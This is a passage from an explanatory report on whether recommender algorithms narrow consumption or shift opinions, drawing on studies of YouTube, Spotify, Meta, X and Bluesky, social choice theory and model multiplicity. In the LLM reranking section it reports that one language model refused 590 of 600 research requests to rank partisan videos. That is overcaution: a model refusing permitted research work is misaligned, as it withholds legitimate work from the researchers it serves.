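In week 1, YouTube offered these participants videos that leaned their way, as the earlier audits had found. But the participants chose videos that leaned much further, which fits the results from the bots. The same pattern was weaker among liberal participants. The videos offered to the very liberal group in week 1 had an average slant of −0.13.

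By week 4, the slant had moved towards zero for every group. The exact sizes of the changes are uncertain because the comparison is between the same participants three weeks apart, and some had stopped using YouTube by week 4. Someone who watches ten centrist videos also gets the same near-zero average as someone who watches five from each side, so the average alone doesn't show whether people saw both sides. Yu and colleagues interpret the change as greater variety, which is plausible because a quarter of the added videos came from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

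### When a language model does the ranking

The YouTube data described so far end in early 2023. Language models can now rank videos by their content, which might match recommendations more closely to a viewer's politics. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this with the sidebar lists that the earlier bots recorded. They write that recent audits of YouTube have found only very mild ideological narrowing and no "rabbit holes" leading to extremism. They add that researchers still disagree about whether its recommendations favour one political side.

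The study divided the viewing histories of 97 people into 9,848 overlapping sessions. In each session, a language model read summaries of the last ten videos watched and of the 30 that YouTube had suggested next, then reordered the 30. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 with two prompts. In one, they asked only for the best match to the viewer's recent history. In the other, they also asked for a broader range of topics and views, and for conspiratorial or extreme videos to be ranked lower. For comparison, they used a simpler method that ranked videos by how similar their text was to the history.

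The main results cover right-leaning sessions, because there were few left-leaning ones. Each figure in the table is the probability that a video of the given type ranks above one of another type, so 0.5 means that neither tends to rank higher.

| Ranking method | Same topic as history | Same political lean | Conspiratorial or extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
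| Text similarity | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Language model, match only | 0.57–0.61 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.50–0.62 |

Asking the models for a closer match therefore made the top ten videos match more closely in politics as well as topic, and cover a narrower range of views. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up the list, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Sol refused 590 of 600 requests when a further prompt explicitly asked for partisan videos, so its safety training may also have affected the main test.

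The second prompt reversed much of this. The figure for conspiratorial and extreme videos fell to between 0.24 and 0.43, depending on the model. Much of the improvement in topic match disappeared too, but the lists still matched the topics in the history slightly better than YouTube's order did. The variety of views returned to about YouTube's level without clearly exceeding it.

Topic and politics are hard to separate in real viewing histories, since someone who watches conservative videos about immigration gives a ranker both signals. Ghasemian and colleagues therefore built artificial sessions in which the candidate videos were either on the same topic from the opposite side or on another topic from the same side. For abortion and immigration, the language models mostly matched videos by topic, so they ranked opposing views highly. For elections, they tended to match them by politics instead.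 When every candidate video was on the same topic, all the rankers favoured the side the viewer had been watching.

YouTube's score of 0.50 for political lean describes only the order of the 30 videos, which YouTube had already chosen with the viewer in mind, so it does not show that the recommendations were politically neutral. Nobody watched the reordered lists, so the study measures what people would have been offered, not what they would have played. The labels for conspiratorial and extreme videos are also rough. When the researchers checked them against human judgements, 38% of the videos the labelling model had flagged were false alarms.

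### Podcasts and music on Spotify

Politics is a small part of what most people watch or listen to, and the best experiment on variety outside politics tested podcast recommendations. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed a test that Spotify ran for two weeks in spring 2019 on 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a model used each person's music history and demographic details to choose the podcasts. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

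Personalised lists increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. To measure individual diversity, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(sum over categories of s × ln s)

where s is a category's share of the person's listening. It is 0 for someone who plays only comedy, 0.33 for a 90/10 split between comedy and news, and 0.69 for an even split. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised lists.

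That figure mixes two effects, because the personalised lists also led more people to try a podcast. If these newcomers played only one each, average entropy would fall even if nobody else changed their habits. In a revised version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimated an almost identical fall, 11.3%, among people who would have played a podcast with either list. If the calculation includes everyone, entropy instead rises by 21%, because people who played nothing count as zero, and there were fewer of them with the personalised lists.

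The researchers also measured how much listeners differed from one another. They compared each person's mix of categories with the group's average mix using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match and 0 when no categories overlap. They then averaged (1 − cosine)² across listeners. For the four listeners in the first section, this average is 0.25 when each plays only their own artist and 0 when they all share A and B. With personalised podcasts, the average rose by about 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753.

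Holtz and colleagues call this aggregate diversity, but it differs from collective diversity as defined in this report. If everyone divided their time equally among all the categories, consumption would be spread as evenly as possible, but aggregate diversity would be 0 because everyone would have the same mix.

In the Spotify experiment, each person's listening became narrower, and people became less like each other. The simulations on Amazon data mostly showed the opposite, as did an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), cited by Holtz and colleagues, where a recommender slightly broadened individual choices or left them unchanged and made overall demand more concentrated. The results differ partly because the recommendations replaced different things. People in Spotify's control group saw the same list as everyone else of their gender, age group and country, so personal lists were almost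 bound to make listeners less alike. The four listeners, by contrast, went from separate favourites to a shared list.

After the test, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. The narrower listening therefore seems to have come from the lists rather than from a lasting change in taste, though two weeks is a short time for tastes to change.

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) used records of more than 100 million users from July 2019 to compare the songs people chose themselves with the songs Spotify chose for them. They measured variety by placing songs in a mathematical space where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together, so two Beatles songs count as less varied than a funk track and a Gregorian chant. For the vast majority of users, the songs Spotify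 chose were closer together than the songs they chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over a year also shifted away from Spotify's selections.

This comes close to the comparison with unaided choice, but it doesn't show that recommendations cause narrower listening. Anderson and colleagues say that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. Their category of songs chosen by Spotify also includes charts and playlists compiled by human editors. *Follow the guides* (2021) separates algorithmic from editorial recommendations and reports that they can push the variety of a person's listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of user.

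*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people listened to a larger set of music after adopting Spotify. This makes any two people's listening more likely to overlap by chance. If two people each pick 10 songs at random from 100, they share one on average, but if they each pick 20, they share four. After adjusting for this, the study found that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike, especially among heavy users. But Spotify gives people a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, and the catalogue may account for much of the change.

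The evidence from one company suggests that people listen more widely when they join, that the songs chosen for them are less varied than the ones they choose themselves, and that personalised podcast lists narrow their listening compared with lists of hits. These findings are compatible because each is based on a different comparison.

### Why reviews disagree

Wider research on echo chambers also reaches different conclusions, depending on the method used. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies published up to the end of 2023. Studies of homophily (people's tendency to connect with others like themselves) and studies of large sets of platform data often supported the idea that social media create echo chambers. Surveys and other studies of everything people read and watch tended to contradict it. An earlier review of 55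 studies by Terren and Borge (2021) found much the same split between studies using records of online behaviour, which clearly showed echo chambers, and those using people's own reports, which did not.

Both sets of results can be right about the same person. Suppose 95% of the political messages someone reposts on one platform come from their own side. If that platform provides a tenth of their news, and 55% of the rest comes from their side, then 59% of all their news does. A researcher who maps their reposts would see an echo chamber, while one who asks about all their news sources would see a fairly mixed range of views.

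Reposts are also a poor measure of exposure, because people see many posts they would never repost. Studies of political networks tend to leave out the many users who hardly engage with politics. In the first week of Yu and colleagues' experiment, news made up less than 5% of the videos participants watched. In surveys, people may misremember what they read or prefer to describe themselves as open-minded.

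According to Hartmann and colleagues, a review by Arguedas and colleagues for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found no evidence for the echo chamber hypothesis, the claim that social media divide people into separate and increasingly polarised groups. For most people, this fits the evidence from YouTube well. About two-thirds of the histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled were almost entirely centrist, and the heaviest partisan viewers chose more partisan material than the recommendations offered. But the review's finding is compatible with a small minority consuming very one-sided material, and Yu and colleagues note that such people are unusually active in politics.

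Counting studies can't show how much of this is due to recommenders. Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for filter bubbles too, so their totals combine the effects of software with those of people's own choices about whom to follow. They also left "recommendation algorithms" out of their search terms because including such terms produced over 10,000 results, so they may have missed many studies of recommenders.

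Most of the studies concern the United States, and few look at short-video apps. On YouTube, people could choose from dozens of suggestions, and partisan viewers picked videos more partisan than the average suggestion. Viewers have less choice on an app such as TikTok, which plays one recommended video after another, so the recommender has more influence over what they see.

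## Whether a changed feed changes opinions and learning

A recommender can change what people see without changing their opinions. To test whether opinions change too, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and later ask them about their views. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the feeds.

Many of these experiments measure polarisation, which has two common meanings. Issue polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policies such as gun control. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, usually measured on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone can become more conservative without liking Democrats any less, so a finding about one kind may not apply to the other.

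### Switching off the ranked feed at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. In the best known, reported by Guess and colleagues in 2023, some users had a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the ranked one. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results.

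People with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms, liked and commented less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

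The result for polarisation is less surprising given that the chronological feed barely changed the political balance of what people saw. With ranking, 53.7% of what people saw on Facebook came from sources that shared their politics and 20.7% came from the other side. With the chronological feed, the figures were 48.1% and 18.7%. Both shares fell by about a tenth, so people still saw roughly 2.6 like-minded posts for each post from the other side.

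Another experiment in the project did change that balance, cutting exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation. This tests the echo chamber idea more directly, but most of the replacement posts came from sources on neither side, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of seeing opposing views.

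The ranked feed was also unusual during these months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to it, intended to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

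If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the gap between the chronological feed and Meta's ordinary ranked feed would have been about 22%, not 41%. This estimate probably overcorrects because the drop began only in November, and the two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. It doesn't show that the ordinary feed changes opinions, but it does mean that the null result comes from comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had made more cautious than usual.

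Guess and colleagues also cautioned that three months may be too short, and that the chronological feed still carried posts that friends had found in their own ranked feeds and shared.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Researchers can't easily make a real platform's recommendations more one-sided, so Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) built their own video site for *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*. The site looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched or skipped a first video, then chose the next from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos in one sitting.

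Some participants got recommendations mostly from the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides. The researchers took YouTube's own recommendations and rearranged them, making the slanted version more one-sided than YouTube was at the time. Participants answered questions about their views a week before the session and again just after it.

Across three experiments with 7,851 people, the feed's slant changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their policy views or their feelings about the other party. A version of the study published in 2025 added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to nearly 9,000 people.

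This is good evidence that a short chain of slanted recommendations does not quickly change minds, but much weaker evidence about the effects of watching such videos every evening for a year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their design could miss effects on a small, especially susceptible group.

They also warn that academic experiments have trouble detecting small effects. A common rule of thumb shows why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a simple experiment needs about

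people per group = 16 ÷ d²

An experiment needs 400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and 6,400 to detect a difference of 0.05. An effect too small for most experiments to detect could still matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

The Meta experiment took a ranked feed away from people who already had one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested giving a ranked feed to people who didn't have one. They ran their study in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation, which they could do because users could choose between the algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab.

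The researchers asked 4,965 active American users which feed they normally used, then paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. At the start, 1,206 used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one. About 85% reported keeping to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table shows some of the answers at the end.

| Feed before → feed during the study | Priorities shared with Republicans | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
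|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The first column shows the average share of a person's top policy priorities that Republicans tend to stress, such as immigration and crime. The second concerns the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the third concerns Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

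Because people had chosen their original feeds themselves, the only fair comparisons are between the first two rows and between the last two. Switching the algorithm on moved all three answers in a conservative direction (first pair), while switching it off made almost no difference (second pair).

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index. Switching on the feed algorithm moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. This is a small change for one person, but it could matter in a close election if it lasted and affected votes, which the study did not measure.

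Switching off moved the index by 0.02, also in a conservative direction. This result was not significant, but it is more precise than the significant one because it comes from three times as many people. That matters because a difference in significance alone doesn't prove that two effects differ, since the insignificant estimate may be too imprecise. The reported p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a liberal shift of 0.12. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to sample size.

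### Why switching off may not undo the effect

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 11.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts were only slightly more common in the algorithmic feed.

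People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Once someone follows an activist, that activist's posts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off no longer removes them.

A few accounts can make a large difference to a chronological feed, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most. If someone follows 40 accounts that each post once a day and adds two activists who each post ten times a day, the activists supply a third of the feed. In the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. That figure comes from a small number of participants who installed the extension.

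The accounts people followed are probably only part of the explanation. The switch raised the proportion of people who followed any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, and anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4. Some people may have added to the conservative accounts they already followed, which the first figure would not include. Others may have changed their minds because of posts in the algorithmic feed and then kept their new opinions without needing reminders.

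No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the experiment. The idea that the effect persists rests on comparing two different groups, and people who had chosen the chronological feed were on average older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. Some of the chronological users had probably also seen the ranked feed earlier, since Twitter introduced it in 2016.

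Even so, the result changes how to interpret the Meta experiment. If a ranked feed has already influenced whom people follow and what they think, removing it for three months may change little. Finding no effect from removing an algorithm therefore does not show that introducing one is harmless.

Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving removes both the ranking and the accounts they follow. According to Gauthier and colleagues, one such study found that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Another, before the 2020 election, found a fall in self-reported net votes for Trump, but the fall did not meet the study's preset significance threshold.

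### Whether the effect on X is a filter bubble

A filter bubble should strengthen the views people already hold, moving liberals left and conservatives right. On X, the average shift went in one direction, and neither affective polarisation nor party identification changed measurably.

The content of the feeds supports the same conclusion. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts shown to Democrats in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%. By this measure, the algorithm showed Democrats a slightly wider range of views than the accounts they followed did. The shift in opinion is better described as an effect of the feed's political lean than of a narrow range of views.

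However, the algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side, which is closer to what the filter bubble idea predicts. The changes in opinion also seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test the difference between the groups reliably. If Republicans moved to the right and Democrats did not move, the parties would end up further apart on these issues even though their feelings about each other had not changed.

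The main result also comes from a fairly small group. By the rule of thumb above, a comparison of two groups of 600 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 or more. Adjusting for characteristics such as party and education added some precision, and the p-value for the combined index was 0.004. The separate results for policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine had p-values between 0.007 and 0.026, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

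The experiment covered one platform, X, during one summer, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed Trump. X has changed its ranking since then, and an algorithm that favoured posts from both sides equally might not shift opinion in either direction. The asymmetry is the finding most worth testing on other platforms, since any that suggest accounts to follow could produce it.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

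Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the results. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of only one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025).

A browser extension intercepted the For You feed on X before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The software treated a post as hostile if it had at least four. Before the experiment changed the feeds, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

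In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part for ten days. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feed did not change.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
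| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth, asked while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |

All these scales run from 0 to 100, and the effects are differences from the control groups. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth after the study to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. This comparison is only about the size of the effect, not how long it lasts. The final survey came the day after the experiment, and by then the changes in emotion were no longer significant.

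The two estimates of warmth after the study are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. Oddly, adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. The true effects may well differ in size. But they go in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and the answers given while scrolling show the same pattern. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

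Three differences may explain why the extension worked when Meta's chronological feed, which nearly halved uncivil content, had no measurable effect on polarisation. The extension removed a larger share of the posts it targeted, and it targeted hostility between parties rather than rudeness in general. The participants also saw a lot of politics. X users needed at least 5% political content in their feeds to qualify, and on average about a third of what they saw was political, whereas Iyer reports that political news is only a small part of what people see on Facebook.

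The effect on engagement is uncertain. Participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that any effect would be small. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a true fall of a sixth in likes, which would be serious for a platform.

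This remedy does not depend on making the feed more varied. A feed with equal numbers of hostile posts from both parties would be politically diverse but could still leave people disliking each other more. A feed can also become more pleasant but less varied, as Milli and colleagues found when they rebuilt timelines from people's stated preferences.

### What a feed teaches about other people

Besides changing opinions, a feed can change what people believe about everyone else. In a hypothetical network where 90 people each write one mild post a day and 10 people each write ten hostile ones, a tenth of the people write 100 of the 190 posts, or 53%. If hostile posts also attract more replies, a feed ranked by engagement might raise the hostile share of what readers see to 80%. A reader who takes the feed as a fair sample would conclude that most people are hostile.

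*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, May 2026) tested a remedy on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. A team led by William Brady recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). For eight weeks around the 2024 election, each user had one of three feeds, assigned at random. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and one used a rule called "diversified extremity".

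The third feed gave less prominence to politically extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to favour. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* stresses that the feed did not remove controversial content or select a range of political views. In the invented network above, such a rule would bring the ten hostile people's share of the feed closer to their share of the population.

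The engagement feed showed people more political content and more moral outrage, and made them worse at judging the network's norms. Users had a positive experience with the other two feeds, so showing less contentious content did not require making the experience worse. Bluesky shows new users a chronological feed by default, so for many participants the engagement feed probably amounted to switching an algorithm on.

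The main outcomes were participants' beliefs about other people. According to the study's supplement, participants estimated, for example, what percentage of Bluesky posts were toxic political content and how much each party's supporters disliked the other's. The researchers treated participants' own policy views and their own dislike of the other party as exploratory outcomes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ranking distorts people's perceptions of public opinion than that it changes their own opinions. Participants also had to log in twice a day and post or react at least three times a week, so they may have seen more of their feeds than casual users do.

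Other alternative rankings act on individual posts instead of accounts. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes a field experiment that included five such rankings, with users of Facebook, X and Reddit. One added news from factual and ideologically diverse sources. Another used "bridging", which raises posts that people from both parties endorse. These rules make a feed more varied or more agreeable to both sides, but not necessarily more representative, because a post that both parties like may be quite unlike what most people in either party write.

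### Learning from a narrow selection

The Meta project also measured what people knew, and the chronological feed made no significant difference to their knowledge of the election or the news. Another of its experiments removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People in that experiment saw less political news and knew less about recent events, although Iyer notes that the drop in knowledge was clear only among the participants, not in the estimate for Facebook users in general. Removing reshared posts also reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, so it filtered out some good information along with the bad.

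The effect of selection on political knowledge is hard to study because people already have opinions and get news from many sources. Bahg and colleagues avoided both problems by asking 346 people to learn invented categories. With personalised selection, people explored less of the material and were overconfident about what they had learned. They had no prior opinions about the categories, so the result can't be due to them seeking out views they already agreed with.

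Suppose someone is learning to tell two species of shell apart, and half of all striped shells belong to each species. An app that repeats whatever the learner has looked at before shows them 20 striped shells of the first species. They conclude that stripes identify that species, and every shell they have seen fits this rule. They would be wrong about half the striped shells on a beach. The narrow selection caused the mistake and also hid the evidence that would have made them doubt it.

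Exploration is the obvious remedy here, as it is for items that never get a second chance. Researchers at the University of Rochester tested a form of it with 163 people, adding randomness to the selection of other users' opinions, and reported that it could help in some cases. Even if they had split the participants into just two groups, the rule of thumb suggests they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, which is over three times the shift in political attitudes on X. Finding out whether a little randomness in a real feed makes people better informed would require a much larger test.

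## Whether one best answer exists and lasts when conditions change

Better predictions and more exploration help a system find the option with the highest true score. But a score often combines several goals, or several people's interests, and combining them differently can change which option scores highest. Even an option that is clearly best now may not remain so when conditions change.

### Two goals and no clear winner

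Suppose a platform's operators care about both clicks and satisfaction, meaning how glad people say they were to see an item. They measure each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Item | Clicks | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

None of these items beats another on both goals. An item D that scored 0.4 on each would be a worse choice than B, whichever goal the platform cared about more. The Pareto front is the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. It includes A, B and C but not D.

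If the platform combines the goals as X does, by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results, it has to choose a weight w for clicks and 1 − w for satisfaction. The scores are then

A = 0.2 + 0.7w, B = 0.5, C = 0.9 − 0.7w

At equal weights, A and C tie at 0.55. At w = 0.51, A leads C by 0.557 to 0.543, and at w = 0.49, C leads by the same margin. A tiny change in the weights therefore switches the platform's choice from an item that people click and regret to one that they would value but mostly ignore. B never wins, because A beats it whenever w is above 0.43 and C beats it whenever w is below 0.57.

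*ParetoChat* (2026) calls options like B "unsupported" because they are on the Pareto front but no weighted sum selects them. Whether such options exist depends on the shape of the front. If B scored 0.6 on both goals, it would win for every w between 0.43 and 0.57. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) includes the general theorem that, roughly, if the front bulges outwards with no dents, every option on it wins for some choice of weights. The front for a catalogue of separate items often has dents. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the front curves inwards all the way along, only the options at its two ends can win.

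Missing B does no harm if only averages matter, because a platform that shows A half the time and C half the time averages 0.55 on both goals, which is better than B on each. But that average combines items people regret clicking with items they seldom open. B may still be the better choice for someone who will see only one item and needs it to do reasonably well on both goals.

A different formula can select B. If an item's score is the lower of its two results, A and C get 0.2 and B gets 0.5. This is a simple case of Chebyshev scoring, which scores an option by its worst weighted result. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses the method because, with suitable weights, it can reach the parts of a front that weighted sums miss. Chebyshev scoring still produces a single score, so B is excluded by adding the results, not by using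 one number. However, someone still has to choose the weights, and the front provides no basis for preferring A, B or C.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Combining several people's preferences raises a further problem. Suppose three colleagues must choose one playlist for a shared office.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rock | Jazz | Pop |
| Ben | Jazz | Pop | Rock |
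| Carla | Pop | Rock | Jazz |

Ana and Carla prefer rock to jazz, Ana and Ben prefer jazz to pop, and Ben and Carla prefer pop to rock. Each genre loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting has no best option, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other way of combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. With three or more options, a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking cannot meet all four of these conditions:

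- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, whereas recommenders add up numbers. It therefore doesn't show that a single score can never represent a group. The Wikipedia article *Arrow's impossibility theorem* notes that the theorem doesn't affect voting rules in which people grade each option.

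Suppose the colleagues rate the playlists out of ten. Ana gives rock 10, jazz 6 and pop 0. Ben gives jazz 10, pop 3 and rock 0, and Carla gives pop 10, rock 3 and jazz 0. The totals are 16 for jazz and 13 each for rock and pop, so jazz wins. But if Carla feels twice as strongly as her ratings suggest, and the others double her numbers to allow for it, pop wins with 23, even though nobody's ranking has changed.

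Adding people's scores works only if a given score means the same for each person. Arrow thought comparing utility between people was meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that it may be justifiable to use comparable measures of welfare as well as rankings. The Wikipedia article says that Arrow later called his dismissal of ratings a mistake.

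Counting every click equally gives people who click readily more influence than people who rarely click, even if the frequent clickers benefit less.

A personalised recommender can avoid the conflict by giving each colleague a different playlist. The conflict remains when one choice has to serve everyone, as with a language model trained on a single reward. If developers fitted a reward model to the three colleagues' votes on each pair of playlists, it would give all three playlists the same reward, because their positions in the cycle are identical. Someone looking only at the rewards couldn't tell whether the colleagues disagreed or had no preference.

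### Many models that fit equally well

Even with one goal and one user, several models may predict equally well. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a prediction formula, and he wrote that many generally come within 1% of the lowest error. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

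In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. If those models behave differently under new conditions, it matters which one a company picks, but the test gives no reason to prefer the ones that will still work.

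Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate

β − 1 ÷ D

where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they stay infectious. If early data show a rate of 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both fit the data equally well. But in the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. More data from the same early stage would hardly help to tell them apart. Independent evidence about how long patients stay infectious would.

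D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points between models. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones. A larger model trained on far more images did much better on pixelated images, at 55.5%, but accuracy still varied about eight times as much between its versions as it did on ordinary images.

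These disagreements matter for decisions about individuals. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models with similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for up to about half the cases in some tests. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan application that one model rejects and an equally accurate model approves. The applicant could reasonably ask why the lender chose the first model.

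Combining many models' predictions is one remedy, and Breiman reported that it improved both accuracy and stability in a study of toxic chemicals. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly under the conditions that matter in use, such as images from a new type of camera. These tests can narrow the choice of model, but they cover only the conditions that someone thought to include.

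### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Even when several models are about equally good, it can matter whether every company uses the same one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a model can lead to worse decisions overall, even if the shared model is more accurate than what each company used before.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same ranking.

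Sharing the algorithm disadvantages the firm that chooses second. If both firms use it, the top-ranked candidate has always been hired already, so the second firm hires the next on the list. With an independent ranking, the second firm often has a different favourite, who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two jobs to fill, which may do better to meet again and re-rank the candidates than to hire the runner-up from the first meeting.

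The table gives invented figures for the average quality of one firm's hires, depending on what both firms do.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 65 | 63 |
| The algorithm | 68 | 64 |

Each firm gets better hires by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 64. If neither had adopted it, both would have got 65.

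Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that produces this result. The first condition is that when two independent rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

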